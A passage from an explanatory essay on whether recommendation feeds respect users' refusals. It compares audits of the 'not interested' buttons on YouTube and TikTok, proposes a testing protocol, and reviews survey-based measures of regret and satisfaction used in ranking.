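| Wang and colleagues, homepage | Dislikes became history and training labels | Dislike rate −2.44%; repeated dislikes of the same creator −9.60% |
| Wang and colleagues, immersive feed | Skips became training labels | Overall enjoyment +0.40%; repeated skips of the same creator −1.44% |
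| Zou and colleagues, video platform | The team relabelled signs of "tolerance" | Next-day retention up to +0.67% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues, Tencent | Language models predicted dislikes and the reasons for them | Fast skips −9.4%; average watch time +6.2% |

Google's test of dislikes is the most informative because it also compared simpler methods. Adding dislikes only to the history reduced the dislike rate by just 0.34 percent, which could have been due to chance, and deleting disliked items from the history reduced it by 0.84 percent. The number of people dismissing recommendations also fell, by 2.05 percent, although the model had not been trained on dismissals. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14 percent, so the improvement did not come mainly from people leaving.

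The 2.44 percent reduction in the live test is much smaller than the 60.8 percent in the simulation, but the two figures measure different things. The simulation measured what the retrieval model offered immediately after a dislike. The live test counted every dislike, including people's first dislike of a subject, which no earlier refusal could have prevented. Other parts of Google's system were already responding to dislikes, too. The 9.60 percent fall in repeated dislikes of a creator is a better measure of whether refusing something worked.

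*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) reports a later live test on Kuaishou in which modelling skips also reduced dislikes and requests for fewer similar videos. This suggests that skips contain some information about what people would refuse, but it doesn't show that people who keep watching what they want to avoid benefit too.

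Retention and watch time are even weaker evidence, because both can rise when a feed becomes harder to leave. In Google's test of skips, the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61 percent. Some of them probably enjoyed the feed more, but others may have wished they could stop.

None of these tests reports results separately for people who refuse a subject and also watch it to the end. A platform could find these people in its existing logs, but outsiders have to rely on scripted accounts. In one such audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an account that explicitly refused a topic ended up seeing about as much of it as an account with no personalisation.

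## Do the "not interested" buttons work?

A "not interested" button works if pressing it changes what the platform shows next. To measure that, researchers need to know what the person would have seen without pressing it. Comparing the feed before and after a press isn't enough, because people tend to press the button when they are seeing a lot of a subject, and that subject might have appeared less often afterward anyway.

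Platforms can run controlled tests of these buttons on their own users. Outsiders have run them by giving some volunteers a button that did nothing, scripting new accounts, and copying one account so the copies could behave differently. Two of these experiments tested YouTube's "Not interested" button in 2022. One found that it prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations, and the other found that it removed 88 percent.

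### A button that did nothing for some users

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different message: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth group, pressing the button sent nothing, and the sixth group never saw the button.

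Mozilla compares the fifth group to patients given a placebo in a medical trial. These volunteers also picked out videos they didn't want more of, so any change that would have happened to their feeds anyway should have happened in the other groups too.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them, about a third of those who had the button, rejected any videos. They rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each.

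The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the person who rejected it. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs and called a recommendation "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video.

| What the button sent | Judged pairs that were bad | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
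| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | About 22% | 43% |

The right-hand column comes from Mozilla's summary of the results, *Does this button work?* Most of the middle column comes from Tubefilter, a news site about online video, which wrongly describes the figures as shares of participants instead of pairs. The 22 percent follows from the 43 percent.

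The rates in the middle column are high because a computer model picked many of the pairs as likely to be similar. Across all recommendations, the model estimated the placebo group's rate at about 2.3 percent, or 23 in every 1,000. If the same percentage reductions apply to that rate, "Not interested" would lower it to about 20 in every 1,000 and "Don't recommend channel" to about 13.

Picking pairs this way may also make the buttons look weaker than they are, because the same effect produces a smaller percentage fall when the outcome is common than when it is rare. A rough correction is to compare odds instead of percentages. This raises the figure for "Not interested" from 11 to about 17 percent and for "Don't recommend channel" from 43 to about 55 percent, assuming the selection ignored which group a pair came from.

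In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the buttons had more effect on YouTube's homepage than on the sidebar beside a playing video, perhaps because YouTube can infer the person's current interest from the video. The effect did not change noticeably between the first week and later ones. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in the placebo group too, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the buttons' effect.

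"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest button to check because its intended effect is the clearest. In the placebo group, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the rejected video's own channel. Among people whose press told YouTube to stop recommending the channel, the figure was about 0.1 percent, so the button mostly worked. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people went back to the channel through a search, although Mozilla doubts that this explains all of them.

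### YouTube's objection

YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a spokeswoman told the *New York Times*, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She said doing so could create echo chambers. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do*, the company also said the tools apply to a particular video or channel.

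One reasonable objection to Mozilla's scoring of the buttons is that it counts any similar clip as a failure, even though someone who rejects one clip from a news channel may be happy to see the next. Mozilla concedes that a single press doesn't have to suppress a whole topic, and that what people watch afterwards may justify similar recommendations.

But the objection doesn't explain why a blocked channel would ever reappear. It also doesn't help a person in recovery, who wants to stop seeing a subject and would have to refuse it one video at a time. The second experiment also suggests that refusals on YouTube can affect much more than the video or channel refused.

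### Forty refusals from a scripted account

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reports a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run scripted accounts and record what the platform shows them in response. The data come from August 2022, soon after Mozilla's experiment ended.

Each account first watched up to 30 minutes of each of 40 videos on one topic. The topics were the white-nationalist "alt-right", atheists who criticise religion, the political left and the political right. The account then repeated a single action 40 times. To test "Not interested", the account loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a list of channels on the topic, and reloaded the page. If there was no such video, it just reloaded. Five accounts carried out each action on each topic.

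The table gives the percentage of the top ten homepage recommendations that were on the topic, before and after the 40 repetitions. The last column averages the percentage changes for the four topics.

| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reload the homepage | 20 → 22 | 32 → 38 | 20 → 34 | 32 → 42 | +32% |
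| Not interested | 18 → 0 | 42 → 2 | 28 → 10 | 26 → 2 | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | 20 → 0 | 32 → 24 | 30 → 0 | 24 → 4 | −77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 28 → 10 | 44 → 22 | 30 → 16 | 36 → 24 | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 20 → 4 | 30 → 10 | 24 → 28 | 32 → 16 | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | 12 → 8 | 34 → 22 | 32 → 18 | 26 → 16 | −38% |
| Open a recommended video and dislike it | 20 → 8 | 42 → 14 | 32 → 24 | 26 → 34 | −30% |

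Each percentage is based on only about 50 recommendations, so small differences between actions mean little. But "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only actions that produced a statistically significant reduction in all four topics. The topic became somewhat more common in the accounts that only reloaded the page, so it was not fading by itself.

After "Don't recommend channel", almost none of the remaining videos on the topic came from channels the account had rejected, but videos from other channels kept appearing. "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic from both rejected channels and other channels. YouTube evidently treated a "Not interested" press as information about more than one video, whether or not the company intended that.

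None of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always collected these recommendations beside the same video, which was on the topic, and they suggest that the current video affects them more than the person's earlier actions do. Someone who has refused diet videos on the homepage but opens one from a search can therefore expect to see more of them beside it.

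### Why the two results differ so much

The simplest difference is how often the button was pressed. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months, probably on various subjects, while a scripted account could refuse the same topic up to 40 times in a few hours. The two figures could describe the same button if each press removes 11 percent of whatever remains of a topic. After 18 presses, about 12 percent (0.89^18) would be left, a reduction of 88 percent.

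The experiments also covered recommendations in different places. The 88 percent is for the homepage, while Mozilla's 11 percent combines the homepage and the sidebar. In Liu and colleagues' test, unwanted recommendations beside videos fell by an average of 9 percent, which could have been chance. If four-fifths of a person's unwanted recommendations appeared beside videos, the combined reduction would be 0.2 × 88 + 0.8 × 9, or about 25 percent.

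The two studies also counted different things. Mozilla's assistants looked for videos too similar to the rejected one, whereas Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels as on or off the topic. This may help explain why the buttons ranked differently. If the videos most like a rejected one tend to come from the same channel, blocking that channel prevents many of them, but it is less effective against a topic spread over dozens of channels. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because "Don't recommend channel" was also the most effective button in Mozilla's data when the researchers counted only videos from other channels.

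Finally, the volunteers had real accounts, many probably with years of viewing history. All of them, including those in the placebo group, could keep watching similar videos or use YouTube's own buttons. The scripted accounts had watched only 40 videos, all on one topic, and watched nothing while they pressed "Not interested". This difference could matter a lot when videos are deleted from the history. Deleting 40 videos removed nearly all of a scripted account's history, while deleting one probably removed a tiny part of a volunteer's.

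Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. Mozilla's figure is the better guide for ordinary users who press the button now and then, while the larger figure better shows what the system can do when someone keeps rejecting a subject and stops watching it.

### Copies of one account that watch and refuse

Someone trying to avoid a subject may keep rejecting it and still watch it. Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested this combination on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

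They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent about which videos an account had watched or skipped. They then replayed those messages from new accounts, so that TikTok treated the new accounts as having the same history. To check the method, they requested the next 200 videos for an original account and four copies, without watching any. The copies' feeds had statistically the same share of cooking videos as the original's, and a far higher share than the feeds of new accounts without the copied history.

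In the first experiment, six copies of an account that had been watching cooking videos each scrolled through 200 more videos. The copies behaved in three ways, with two copies for each.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The first and last rows differ only in the refusals, so they come close to the paired test for a sign error described earlier. Here the refusals far outweighed the watching. Accounts that watched and refused cooking videos also got fewer of them than accounts that skipped them.

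This is good news for people trying to avoid a topic, because it suggests that, at least on TikTok, pressing "not interested" can work even if they keep watching videos about it. The small effect in Mozilla's experiment may therefore be due more to how rarely people pressed the buttons than to what they kept watching.

The result was less consistent when the researchers added fitness and sports betting and ran the test five times per topic. Watching videos and refusing them led to significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping them in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other five runs, the two methods worked about equally well.

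These accounts also refused every video that a language model classified as on the topic, whereas most of the Kuaishou users described earlier hardly ever refused anything. Kaplan and colleagues note that real users also like, share and comment, and might start watching something else. They accept that many users say the button doesn't work, and point out that a measurable reduction may still fall short of what those users expect.

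### What happened when the refusals stopped

The experiment continued for another 200 videos. Some accounts kept refusing or skipping the topic, while their counterparts switched to watching every video on it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that switched received significantly more videos on the topic than the one that didn't.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
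|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These accounts had resumed watching, so the "relapse" was not necessarily a fault in the feed. If a person skips cooking videos for a week and then watches every one, their interest has probably returned, and a feed that follows it is working properly. Someone who is giving up betting could make the same change during one bad evening, and they might still want the feed to respect their earlier refusals. Scripts ran these accounts and had no wishes of their own, so we can't tell from the experiment which response was right.

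The right-hand column is better evidence of how long a refusal lasts. Those accounts had been watching the videos all along, so the only change was that they stopped pressing the button. In 10 of 15 runs, stopping made no significant difference over the next 200 videos, which suggests that the earlier refusals still had an effect.

The test could miss fairly large increases, though. It compared two accounts with 200 videos each and required 99 percent confidence. If one account received 10 videos on the topic and the other 24, the difference would narrowly fail to count as a relapse.

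### How long an audit stays true

Platforms change, so an audit's findings can go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat two earlier sock-puppet audits of what shapes the "For You" feed. The work took about nine person-months. One audit's code lacked essential parts, and the other's was no longer available. TikTok also changed its web pages several times during the work.

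The earlier audits had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but when the team ran its own accounts in January and February 2025, how long they watched had the strongest influence. Feeds had also become more varied. Measured by their videos' hashtags, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were on average about 10 percent similar, compared with 35 percent in one of the earlier studies.

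It isn't clear that TikTok's algorithm caused all of this. The team found that the choice of similarity measure could change the conclusion. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. When the researchers requested the accounts' data under European privacy law, the watch histories were almost complete but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. TikTok may never have used those likes and follows, in which case the audit compared watching with actions that had no effect.

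An audit of refusals could fail in the same way. If a press on the website never reaches the recommender, researchers will conclude that TikTok ignores refusals when it has not received any. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, which makes this less likely, and the large effect they measured shows that at least some of the presses registered.

Mosnar and colleagues did not test "Not interested", so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the results for that button. But their experience is a reason to treat the YouTube figures, now more than four years old, as evidence only about YouTube in 2022. Finding out how the buttons work today would require running the test again.

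### Finding the button

People can't use a button they don't know about. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US, 274 of whom passed the attention checks. They weighted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users in the US.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
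| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The third column covers only people who knew of the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the last covers only those who had also used it. 44 percent of users did not know about "Not interested". If people with unwanted recommendations were as likely as other users to know about it, about 46 percent of them had used it (0.56 × 0.83).

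Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested". Liu and colleagues note that this contradicts their own audit. But it agrees with Mozilla's experiment, where blocking the channel ranked first and removing the video from the history ranked second. Real users may be accurately reporting what happens when they press a button a few times on an account with a long history. However, the ratings come from small groups of 48 to 122 people.

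Making the control easier to reach increases its use. Each of YouTube's controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's took one. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. Mozilla found no sign that the button reduced how much people watched.

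On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not interested".

### Asking for less of a subject by name

Since late 2025, Meta has added controls that let people name a subject instead of refusing videos one by one. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists a person's inferred interests. People can choose to see more or less of each topic, or type in another. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, a change made in Reels, the app's short-video feed, also applies to its Explore page.

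Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that the tool reached the main feed in June 2026, but that people could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram's next experiments still did not address some of users' biggest requests.

In February 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based app, introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people ask for more or less of something by writing a public post to the algorithm. *Social media’s next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that a private version followed on June 16. Requests in the private version last one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same article. TikTok's "Manage Topics" also lets people adjust how much they see of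 a subject, but only for about a dozen general categories (*Instagram’s new ‘Your Algorithm’ tool gives you more control over the Reels*).

These controls let people say what they want to see, which a viewing log doesn't record. A person who has watched diet videos for months may find dieting near the top of Instagram's list, and can then tell the app that they don't want more of these videos even though they watched them. Auditors could also check whether a topic moves down the list after a series of refusals, as well as whether the feed changes.

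A request that expires after seven days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a film, but someone in recovery who is avoiding diet videos would have to renew it every week. Asking in a public post would reveal the problem to other users. A broad category such as food or fitness would cover recipes the person still enjoys as well as crash diets. Even a precise topic typed in by hand could remove supportive posts, unless the system also considers each post's stance toward the topic.

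None of the three experiments above tested these controls, and the companies' descriptions of them don't show that they work. Requests to see less of a subject need to be tested in the same way as the buttons.

### A protocol for testing a refusal

The following design combines the strengths of the three experiments and works for a button or a topic control. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Measure the baseline.** Create accounts that show no interest in the subject and record how much of it they receive. Kaplan and colleagues found that cooking made up 8.5 percent of such a feed but sports betting only 1.5 percent, so "back to normal" means something different for each subject.

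2. **Match the accounts.** Give one account an interest in the subject, copy its history to the others, and run them all at the same time. If copying isn't possible, have every account watch the same videos in the same order. Treat the pair of accounts, not the single video, as the unit of analysis. If chance makes the gap between matched accounts vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 16 pairs give a standard error of 2 points, and a real gap of 6 points would usually be detectable.

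3. **Check that the refusals arrive.** Use the app that most people use, and request the accounts' data afterwards to see whether the platform recorded the presses. Discard accounts that the platform has banned or restricted.

4. **Choose the outcome measure in advance.** Judge what the videos contain, not just their hashtags, and count the homepage and the recommendations beside videos separately. Report new channels separately from refused ones. A useful score is the share of the excess that the refusal removes, (W − R)/(W − B), where W is the subject's share of the feed for accounts that only watch, R is its share for accounts that also refuse, and B is the baseline. If W is 30 percent, R is 12 and B is 5, the refusal has removed 72 percent of the excess.

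5. **Continue after the last refusal.** Measure the feed after a day, a week and a month, while some accounts keep refusing and others stop. For a control with a time limit, continue past the limit. Repeat the whole audit every few months, using the same published code.

6. **Make attention and refusal conflict.** Include all four combinations in the table below.

| | Never refuses | Refuses every video on the subject |
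|---|---|---|
| **Watches to the end** | Behaves like an enthusiast | Behaves like an avoider who can't look away |
| **Skips** | Behaves like someone indifferent | Behaves like an avoider who can |

The top row is the paired test for a sign error, and the right-hand column tests whether watching makes a refusal less effective. Suppose the subject makes up 5 percent of the feed for accounts that skip and refuse, but 15 percent for accounts that watch and refuse. The platform would then be responding to refusals but giving them less weight when they come from the people whose attention is hardest to control. Kaplan and colleagues tested every combination except skipping and refusing.

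The auditor should also vary how often the accounts refuse. An account that watches every diet video but refuses only one in 50 behaves more like a real avoider than one that refuses them all. If the first refusal has little effect and the twentieth has a large one, the platform can truthfully say that the button works, even though most people who press it will see no change.

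## Asking people what they regret or value

Most people rarely press a refusal button, so a platform may have to ask them whether they want more or less of a subject. With a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask and about which video, so it can learn from people who would never press the button. But the wording matters a great deal, because several of the questions platforms use might not distinguish someone who wants a subject from someone trying to avoid it.

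### Choosing the question

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report the conclusions of a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish surveys about a single item, such as a video, from surveys about a session or the whole service. Changes in ranking barely affect answers about the whole service. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major ranking change, it found no difference in general well-being.

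Cunningham and colleagues add that a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, such as those with eating disorders, since a 1 percent change overall could come from a 10 percent change for one user in ten. A question about one video or subject is therefore more likely to reveal a sign error.

The timing of the question also matters. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou survey that appears under a video once the person has watched seven seconds or half of it. This gives them something to judge but leaves out videos they skip immediately. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, tested three questions at Meta by showing them right after randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones. Asking at the end of the day gives people more time to reflect,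 but by then they may have forgotten individual videos.

The table lists some questions that companies and researchers have used, with a guess at how someone trying to avoid the subject might answer.

| Question | When people answer | Possible answer from an avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | During the video | "Satisfied", if it was well made |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | Right after it | "A great deal", if "interests" means whatever holds their attention |
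| Was this video worth your time? | Right after it | "Mostly", if it contained a useful warning |
| How likely are you to come back for more posts like this? | Right after it | "Likely", as an honest prediction |
| Do you regret this session? | After the session or that evening | "Yes", without identifying a subject |
| Do you want to see posts like this? | While reviewing a set of posts | "No" |

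Only the last question asks about direction. The question about coming back is especially risky because someone who can't look away may correctly predict that they will come back. Bakhshi and colleagues recommend it because it predicts next-day returns better than the other two Meta questions.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Workshop participants reported significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey offered a single unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones up to "absolutely outstanding". That scale helps separate good videos from excellent ones, but it can't show how strongly someone wants to avoid a video.

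### What people report regretting

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any YouTube video they regretted. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Only 1,662 of them (about 4 percent) reported anything, sending 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

Volunteers were 40 percent more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. Recommended videos also made up 71 percent of the reports, but that share means little by itself because YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70 percent of viewing time.

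Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports. They estimated that 12 percent of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or recommended there under the company's own rules. A platform that acted only on rule-breaking videos would therefore miss most of the videos people regretted watching.

The volunteers chose what to report, so the data can't show how often people regret what they watch. The reports also don't correspond closely to sign errors. Where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43 percent of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to those earlier videos. A misread interest in those videos can't explain these recommendations, although a misread older interest might, since Mozilla received at most the last five pages the volunteer had loaded.

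Two smaller studies asked about ordinary sessions instead of waiting for complaints. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week. An app captured their screens every five seconds, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 34,313 of the images. Each evening, participants rated their regret about that day's sessions. They regretted viewing recommended posts and comments most, and messaging and searching least. They also regretted sessions started without a goal more than sessions with any particular purpose.

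In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 1,445 sessions from 21 people. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (0.76 compared with 0.36). When both were in one model, the effect of length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used productivity apps.

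Neither study can show which videos caused the regret. A session of 60 short videos might include one the person wanted to avoid, or none.

### What Twitter's users wanted from their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 US users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

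Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary), but among political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52 percent of the time, or 45 percent of the time if both were political.

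The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. Other experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed, so the feed seems to hold their attention partly with political tweets they would rather see less of. But Milli and colleagues compared two feeds rather than comparing each person's clicks with that person's wishes, so their results don't show how many people experienced a sign error.

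They also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, it could still cause social harm, because it became less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

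Breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random, greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected around half of them, so a real platform might find better tweets to show.

### Ten coins and one minute of scrolling

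*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 say they want (stated preferences) with what their behaviour suggests they want (revealed preferences).

To measure revealed preferences, the researchers gave participants one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. To measure stated preferences, they showed participants eight different posts from the same categories and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

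The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. They interviewed only people with a gap, and the final sample had 20 participants, so the study can't estimate how common the problem is.

The threshold is also loose. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give one coin to six of them. If that person clicked on a low-quality post from one of those six categories, they would count as having a gap without having said they wanted to avoid it. People also can't give a post fewer than zero coins, so the method doesn't distinguish indifference from wanting less. Letting people also spend coins to remove posts would fix this.

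In the interviews, participants arranged a feed for an invented person, choosing from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. The participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' result. But participants were choosing for somebody else, from posts that Kim and colleagues had deliberately balanced, and both conditions may have encouraged fairness.

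One participant described something close to a sign error, in which liking one conspiracy post led the platform to flood their feed with similar posts they didn't want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model how people can spend a long time on something and get little from it. They assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy. In their model, the problem arises because the platform treats everything people do as what they want.

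Each person in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another:

1. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person continues to the next item without thinking.
2. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.
3. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, items are worth v on average. After that, they are worth nothing.
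4. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent on something worth W.

It follows that the reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items per visit and the impulsive self adds p/(1 − p) more. The average net value of a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

In this invented example, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
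|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Extremely tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

Making the feed more tempting and making it more worthwhile both raise the session length from six items to nine. But the first change lowers the value of a visit from 4 to 1, while the second raises it to 7. A platform that measured only session length would consider the two changes equally successful.

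An extremely tempting feed would produce the longest sessions, but people also decide, on reflection, whether to visit at all. Someone who foresees the loss quits, and their engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

They argue that a platform has to learn which kind of content it has, and that even a small amount of extra data can help. A survey could provide that data by asking people at random moments whether they still want to be watching. In the example, the reflective self has already had enough for four of every nine items in the tempting feed (44 percent), but only one in nine in the worthwhile feed (11 percent). With 200 honest answers per feed, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so the platform could easily tell the two feeds apart.

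The model doesn't cover people who pay attention to something for a considered reason. Someone with a peanut allergy may read an article about snacks that contain peanuts to learn which ones to avoid. The reflective self chose to read it, so neither self has made a mistake, and the article was worth the time. But a recommender that responded with adverts for those snacks would make a sign error. Asking whether the article was worthwhile wouldn't prevent this, because the reader would truthfully say yes. The platform would have to ask about the article and the snacks separately.

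The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a decision about whose judgement counts, as it was with the people in recovery who searched for content they also wanted to be free of.

### From a few answers to a ranking

A platform can't ask about every video, so it trains a model to predict the answers it would have received. The usual procedure has four steps:

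1. Show a question after a random sample of views.
2. Give more weight to answers from groups that respond less often.
3. Train a model on the answers, then use it to predict a person's answer about every video that the system might show them.
4. Add the prediction, multiplied by a weight w, to the engagement score.

Suppose a crash-diet video has a predicted engagement of 0.9 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.2, while a gardening video has 0.6 and 0.7. The gardening video ranks first only if w, the weight on satisfaction, is above 0.6, because its 0.5-point advantage in satisfaction has to make up for a 0.3-point deficit in engagement. If the platform sets w lower than that, even a perfect predictor of satisfaction doesn't change the order of these two videos.

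Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's short videos. Each day the company asks a random sample of people how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Meta uses the predictions in the final ranking formula and also earlier, when the system selects candidate videos.

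The new model is clearly better than the rules it replaced. Precision, the share of videos marked as matching that did match, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent. Recall, the share of matching videos the system found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Together with the accuracy Meta reports, these figures imply that about 39 percent of the surveyed videos matched people's interests, so the old rules were only about nine points more precise than picking videos at random.

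Kuaishou had few survey answers and enormous behavioural logs, so it had to keep the logs from outweighing the answers. Li, He and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data can't change. The main ranking model can use what these parameters have learned. An extra training loss compares pairs of videos and pushes the main model to rank the one that satisfied people above the one that didn't. The app ranks videos by the main model's score alone, so the survey answers can affect the ranking only through training.

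Survey answers can also help judge changes that don't use them directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis of what happened when the company added predictions of deliberate negative feedback to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 percent less common. This suggests that refusals and survey answers partly match as signs of what people don't want.

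### Whether people keep coming back

Companies usually adopt a ranking change only if it doesn't drive people away. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention, or whether people keep using the service. Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. In 2024, the workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence of a link.

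Companies have since published some results from live tests.

| Test | Survey answers | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Reels, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%; low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Improved, but Meta gives no figure |
| Li, He and colleagues, first setting, 7 days | Satisfied +0.93%; dissatisfied −0.65% | Time in app +0.40% | +0.042% |
| Li, He and colleagues, second setting, 7 days | Satisfied +0.53%; dissatisfied −1.13% | Time in app +0.34% | +0.043% |

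Bakhshi and colleagues also report that their question about coming back improved retention and engagement in live tests and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that a platform can use surveys in ranking without losing users. But the retention gains at Kuaishou were tiny, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

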